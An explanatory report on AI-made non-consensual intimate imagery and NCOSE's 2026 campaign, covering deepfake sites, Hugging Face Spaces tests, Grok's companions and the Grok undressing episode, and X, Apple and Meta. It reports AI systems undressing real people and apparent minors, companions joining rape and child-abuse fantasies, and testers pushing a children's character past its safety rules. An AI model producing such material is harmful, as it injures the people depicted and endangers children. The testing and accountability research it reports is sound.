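MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reports that a notice on the site blamed data loss and a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn. The provider had not been identified when 404 Media reported the closure in *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, and there is no evidence that either NCOSE or GitHub's rule contributed to the closure.

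MrDeepFakes had itself grown out of an earlier ban. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how Reddit closed a deepfake forum with over 90,000 subscribers in 2018 and many members moved to MrDeepFakes. SWGfL, the charity that runs Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, welcomed the site's closure but called it "one small brick removed from a towering wall" in *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*.

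Other sites have continued to host AI-made NCII. Researchers who checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 found it on 88 sites, 38 of them dedicated to it (Novaknown, *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running*, 2026). That September, the Manhattan district attorney seized the domain names of 12 deepfake sites that had hosted AI-generated videos of more than 1,200 people (Greig, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, 2026).

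Nudify tools are also thriving. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) identifies nearly 200 nudifying programs that people without technical skills can use. Indicator, an investigative outlet, found that ten leading nudify sites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits to its main address, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. The visit figures don't measure how many fake nudes were made, and they can't show what would have happened without GitHub's rule. Established sites already had their code, so the rule is more likely to hinder amateurs who want to build new ones.

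Developers and users can also move to other sites. In 2025, after payment processors pressed Civitai into banning models of real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still there over a week later.

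Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small apps that let anyone run a model in a browser. This makes it a more direct route to a fake nude than GitHub, where a user must usually download and install the software. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested Spaces for AI Forensics, a European research group. They used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video, and found that only 3 per cent checked the output for explicit material and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. They then prompted nine leading image-editing models to make a person in an AI-generated picture topless, and seven did so.

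For the third test, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73 per cent of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7 per cent targeted a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved a recognisable person, so most apparent targets were not celebrities. The researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

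Bouchaud and Semenzin treat the 73 per cent as a minimum because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. But the figure could just as well be too high for Spaces in general, since people whose requests fail elsewhere may be especially likely to try an unfamiliar app, and someone who rewords a request after an error counts more than once. Even so, hundreds of sexual requests in a week to apps that never worked are strong evidence of demand.

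Hugging Face already prohibits sexual content made without consent, but its rule, like GitHub's, does little unless someone looks for violations. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (August 2026) reports that the group built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce NCII. GitHub would find such a check harder to run, because it mostly stores code and would have to get each program working before testing it. It could more easily search project descriptions and links for signs of abuse, which would partly meet NCOSE's request for proactive moderation.

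## The 2026 entries on AI companions and image generators

NCOSE's 2026 list, revealed on 31 March, included Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Daily Citizen's *Zuckerberg, Grok, Messaging Platforms Dominate 2026 Dirty Dozen List* (2026) reports that Grok was the first large language model (an AI system that writes text in reply to a user) to appear on the list. NCOSE objected to Grok's companions and its image generator. GitHub had stored other people's software and couldn't see what they did with it, but xAI designs the companions, runs the image generator and can change either for every user at once, so it is much harder for xAI to blame others.

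### Grok's companions

An AI companion is a chatbot with a persistent character, built for friendship, romance or play. xAI launched its first two for paying subscribers in July 2025. Ani is a possessive anime-style girlfriend, and Bad Rudi is a foul-mouthed red panda. According to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, xAI designed both to change as the user builds a "relationship" with them, with Ani becoming sexually explicit. By August, xAI had added a male counterpart, Valentine. Good Rudi is a milder version of the panda that tells children's stories.

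The relationship has levels, as in a game. NCOSE's *X Must Add Stringent Age Verification* (2025) quotes a New York Times report that users who reach higher levels unlock racier content, such as Ani in lingerie. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, also found phone notifications inviting users back to sexual scenarios and "streaks" that reward regular use. Its assessment, *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), reports that the website didn't check ages at all, while the app asked users for their age and accepted the answer. Users who said they were under 18 got Good Rudi as their only companion, but minors who lied about their age got the adult characters.

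Apple's store rated the Grok app as suitable from age 12 in 2025, according to NCOSE's *The Danger of Grok's New AI Companions*. By January 2026, the rating was 13. xAI's terms allow 13-year-olds to use it with a parent's permission. These facts are the strongest part of NCOSE's case on companions, because anyone can check them and they don't depend on how a tester behaves.

The conversations are harder to judge. NCOSE first called for Ani's removal in July 2025. Haley McNamara, now its executive director, told the Christian Post that "with minimal testing" the character had described itself as a child and joined in a fantasy about being choked. X did not reply to the newspaper, according to The Christian Post's *NCOSE demands Elon Musk's X remove Grok's 'pornified' AI companion*. For the 2026 list, McNamara tested the adult companions again. She found that they would take part in fantasies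 about rape and sex trafficking and, after multiple prompts, about child sexual abuse.

NCOSE concludes that xAI "builds chatbots to normalize rape, sexual violence, and prostitution", but the tests don't show that intent. xAI clearly meant Ani to be sexual, since it advertised the feature and made users work towards it. But a character following a tester into a violent fantasy shows that xAI set weak limits, and is little evidence of what xAI wanted. Weak limits are still a serious charge, because a 13-year-old can open the product by typing a false birth year.

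In NCOSE's most striking result, a researcher got Good Rudi to bypass its safety rules and tell a graphic story about two young adults. The press statement "Grok's Chatbot for Kids Exposed for Sexually Explicit Content" (NCOSE, 2026) reports that the character first offered a childish story and told the graphic one "after some prompting". NCOSE doesn't say in the statement how many attempts this took, and it judged the text too explicit to publish, so outsiders can't assess how hard the researcher pushed. An adult who sets out to break a chatbot's rules will often succeed, so this test doesn't show that a child listening to a bedtime story would hear the same thing.

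Common Sense Media's test partly addresses this objection. Between November 2025 and January 2026, its staff used Grok through accounts representing users aged 13 to 17 and avoided sophisticated ways around safeguards that most teenagers wouldn't know. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and gave the teen accounts access to sexual role-play. The test is better evidence of what a teenager might encounter by accident, although Common Sense Media doesn't report how often this happened or how long the conversations lasted.

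NCOSE wants xAI to verify ages properly and to stop Grok from generating sexually graphic content for anyone. Its model for the age limits was Character.AI, a companion service facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat and enforce the ban with age checks. NCOSE's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025) urged the three larger companies to do the same, but conceded that nobody yet knew whether Character.AI's measures worked. In 2026 NCOSE put Character.AI on the milder Watchlist instead of the main list, apparently because the company had promised to change, even though the allegations against its chatbots were the gravest.

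### The undressing episode

xAI also launched an image generator, Grok Imagine, in 2025, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Users of X, Musk's social network, could tag @grok under someone's photo and ask for an altered version, and Grok would post the result publicly. Since the summer, some users had been asking it to undress women in photos. In late December, Musk announced a feature for editing any picture on X with one click, and these requests surged.

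Two research groups measured what followed. AI Forensics, which later tested Hugging Face's apps, published its findings in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, published its findings in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

| | AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
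| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000, collected with no filter for content | 20,000, drawn at random from 4.6 million |
| Sexualised images | 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing | 65 per cent, counting underwear and swimwear |
| Children | 2 per cent showed someone who looked under 18, in any clothing | 0.5 per cent were sexualised images of a likely child |

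The best-known figures come from the second study. The center extrapolated from its sample to estimate that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including some 23,000 of children. The 3 million figure is fairly reliable as a count of revealing pictures, because the sample was large and random and the software that sorted it performed well in testing. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

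Neither figure is a count of victims. The center didn't see the prompts or the original photographs, and it says it can't tell how many images people had consented to, how many began as swimwear photographs, or how many showed no real person. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, nevertheless writes of "millions of nonconsensual sexualized images". AI Forensics partly addresses consent with its finding that 95 per cent of posts mentioning @grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that users were mostly altering strangers' pictures.

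NCOSE made a similar slip with the AI Forensics data. Its *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* cites the 2 per cent figure as if it contradicted Musk's statement that Grok does not allow sexual images of children. But AI Forensics says in a footnote that the people counted in that figure were not necessarily in minimal clothing. According to the Associated Press, AI Forensics found 30 images of young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes, or 0.15 per cent of the sample. Even 30 in a week's sample is too many, and AI Forensics stresses that simple requests were enough to produce this material, with no need to trick Grok.

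### What xAI said and changed

The earliest "statements" came from the chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Between Grok, Trump, and RFK Jr. it’s a dangerous time* (2026) reproduces a 1 January post in which the Grok account told a user that there had been "isolated cases" of images of minors in minimal clothing and that xAI was improving its safeguards. A language model generated such posts in reply to prompts, so they reveal little about what the company knew, although several news stories treated them as admissions or apologies.

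On 3 January, Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X repeated this and said that it removed such material, suspended accounts and worked with the police. When the Associated Press asked xAI for comment, it got the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies" (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*).

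On 9 January X limited image generation by @grok to paying subscribers. AI Forensics and Common Sense Media both accused X of making money from the abuse instead of stopping it. The criticism is fair, though the limit probably reduced the volume, because verified users had previously made only 22 per cent of the images. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop @grok from undressing real people, and said it would block such images where they are illegal. By then AI Forensics was finding minimal clothing in fewer than 10 per cent of the account's images, down from about half.

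These measures left large gaps. WIRED and AI Forensics had reported on 7 January that people were using Grok Imagine, outside X, to make images and videos far more explicit than anything @grok had posted, with full nudity and sexual acts. The new restrictions reportedly didn't apply to the separate Grok app. NCOSE tested both routes from the United States on 16 January and could still make images that stripped people to a bikini on either. Common Sense Media got revealing deepfakes from a free account around the same time, and AI Forensics reported on 20 January that Grok could still sexualise images of individuals.

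Three months later, NBC News found dozens of sexual images and videos of real people that users had made with Grok and posted on X over the previous month. Many showed actresses and pop singers in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes. NCOSE cited the findings in April as proof of a broken promise. They are evidence that Grok's safeguard sometimes failed, but the pictures seem milder than the January ones of people in transparent bikinis, and "dozens" found by reporters can't be compared with an estimate of millions from a random sample. Some may also be lawful. NCOSE had acknowledged in January that certain bikini pictures would arguably fall outside the Take It Down Act.

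xAI gave its fullest account of its child-safety work on 22 April, in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Fernández (2026), who runs the company's government affairs in the Americas, wrote that xAI had sent over 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse, in 2025 and another 127,000 so far in 2026. The daily rate had thus roughly tripled. Better detection would produce such a rise, and so would more abuse, and the letter gives no way to tell them apart.

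In the letter, xAI also admits a failing that NCOSE had once found in GitHub. NCMEC told xAI in late 2025 that its reports lacked details the police needed. xAI says it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January and now includes names, contact details and internet addresses where it has them. NCMEC's complaint prompted this concrete improvement. The letter does not address the companions or the undressing episode.

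### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments had moved quickly. In January, France, Britain and California opened or widened investigations, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February.

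The dispute has since moved to the courts in the United States. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued over sexual images that abusers had made from pictures including school yearbook photographs. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). That suit is consistent with Musk's view that users are to blame.

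On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX. Both states accuse Musk's companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Oregon also claims that offering Grok with such poor safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Because these claims concern the companies' own promises and design choices, Section 230 should be a fairly weak defence. X responded with a long public statement about protecting children. Neither case had been decided by early December.

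### What the listing added

Very little of this can be traced to the Dirty Dozen List. X made its two main changes to image editing about eleven weeks before NCOSE named Grok, after governments on several continents had threatened it. Other campaigners had also acted before the listing. The Consumer Federation of America and its allies asked regulators to investigate "spicy" Grok in August 2025, and Winters (2026) repeated the request for the federation in January. A coalition including the consumer-rights group Public Citizen wrote to the US government in August, October and February. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store over the deepfakes but didn't, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). Such a private threat would probably worry xAI more than a place on the list.

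NCOSE was one of the early critics, and its involvement began before March. It objected to Ani within weeks of the launch, condemned the undressing feature on 2 January and called for federal investigations that month. The listing repackaged this work for parents and the religious press. Its most useful contribution was to keep attention on the companions when almost everyone else was focused on the images. The January investigations and the November state lawsuits are about deepfakes. Few organisations besides NCOSE and Common Sense Media had published tests of what Grok's characters would talk about, and Common Sense Media's is the more careful of the two.

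### X, Apple and Meta

**X** has its own entry, partly for the same images. NCOSE calls it "the front page for sexual abuse online" and says that weak enforcement makes it a safe harbour for abusers. The best evidence comes from women who complained. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, reported several sexualised images that Grok had made of her, one of them from a picture taken when she was 14. X removed some and told her that others broke no rules. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges in a lawsuit filed on 18 November that X at first hid such images only from her and left them visible to everyone else. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that some of the images showed her with her hijab removed. When Spitfire News asked about deepfakes that X had left online after reports, a spokesperson sent a four-day-old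 statement that X acts against illegal content. The January cases show how X behaved before the Take It Down Act required it to remove such images.

**Apple's App Store** is on the list for misleading age ratings and for nudify apps. After the 2024 listing, NCOSE's *Apple Removed Nudifying Apps* declared victory and credited supporters with getting Apple to remove all four apps that NCOSE had brought to its attention. The 2026 entry, NCOSE's *Failing The Kids It Claims To Protect*, names four apps and says that Apple removed them "after journalists exposed them". If these are the same four apps, NCOSE has credited their removal first to supporters and then to journalists. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, still found 47 nudify apps in Apple's store, and Apple removed 28 after the group and CNBC asked about them. Apple removed 15 more in April, after another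 report by the group, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*.

That April, NCOSE asked Apple and Google to stop people from finding such apps through search and advertising. Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that researchers searched both stores with terms commonly used to promote the apps. They found nudify apps easily in March, but by June the same searches no longer turned them up. The institute concludes that both companies had acted. However, a company can also empty the results by blocking the search term, as Google says it does for words like "nudify", and the apps may remain in the stores under blander names. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies legal demands over further apps. Digital Trends' *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* reports that Apple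 removed three and warned the developers of four others. Apple said that it had always banned such apps and had rejected many of them. The press, a city attorney and a coalition of 55 advocacy groups all pressed Apple that spring and summer, so it is impossible to isolate NCOSE's share of the result.

**Mark Zuckerberg**, Meta's chief executive, is the first individual NCOSE has ever listed. The AI part of the case rests on internal guidelines, uncovered by Reuters, that allowed Meta's chatbot to have "romantic" or "sensual" conversations with children. The guidelines forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, which NCOSE, in *Dirty Dozen List Twist*, interprets as permission to describe older minors that way. NCOSE also says that Meta "deliberately designed" the chatbot for such conversations, but the guidelines show only that Meta wrote down what it would tolerate and set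 the line in an indefensible place. Meta's public reply that spring was about a New Mexico jury's separate decision that it had misled people about child safety and should pay $375 million. McCarty (2026), in *NCOSE Just Put Mark Zuckerberg on Its 2026 Dirty Dozen List*, reports that a spokesperson said the company would appeal and was confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

This time NCOSE only repeated its call for the repeal of Section 230 and made no requests of Meta. "We don't think they care enough about protecting children to offer them recommendations," McNamara said at the launch. NCOSE says it had repeatedly raised safety problems with the company. In 2024 it celebrated when Meta introduced restricted Instagram accounts for teenagers, but a coalition of researchers and campaigners later found that 17 per cent of the 47 safety tools they tested worked fully. After Discord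 and Instagram, NCOSE's distrust of company promises is understandable. But Meta no longer has a list of changes that would satisfy NCOSE, so the listing gives it less reason to make any.
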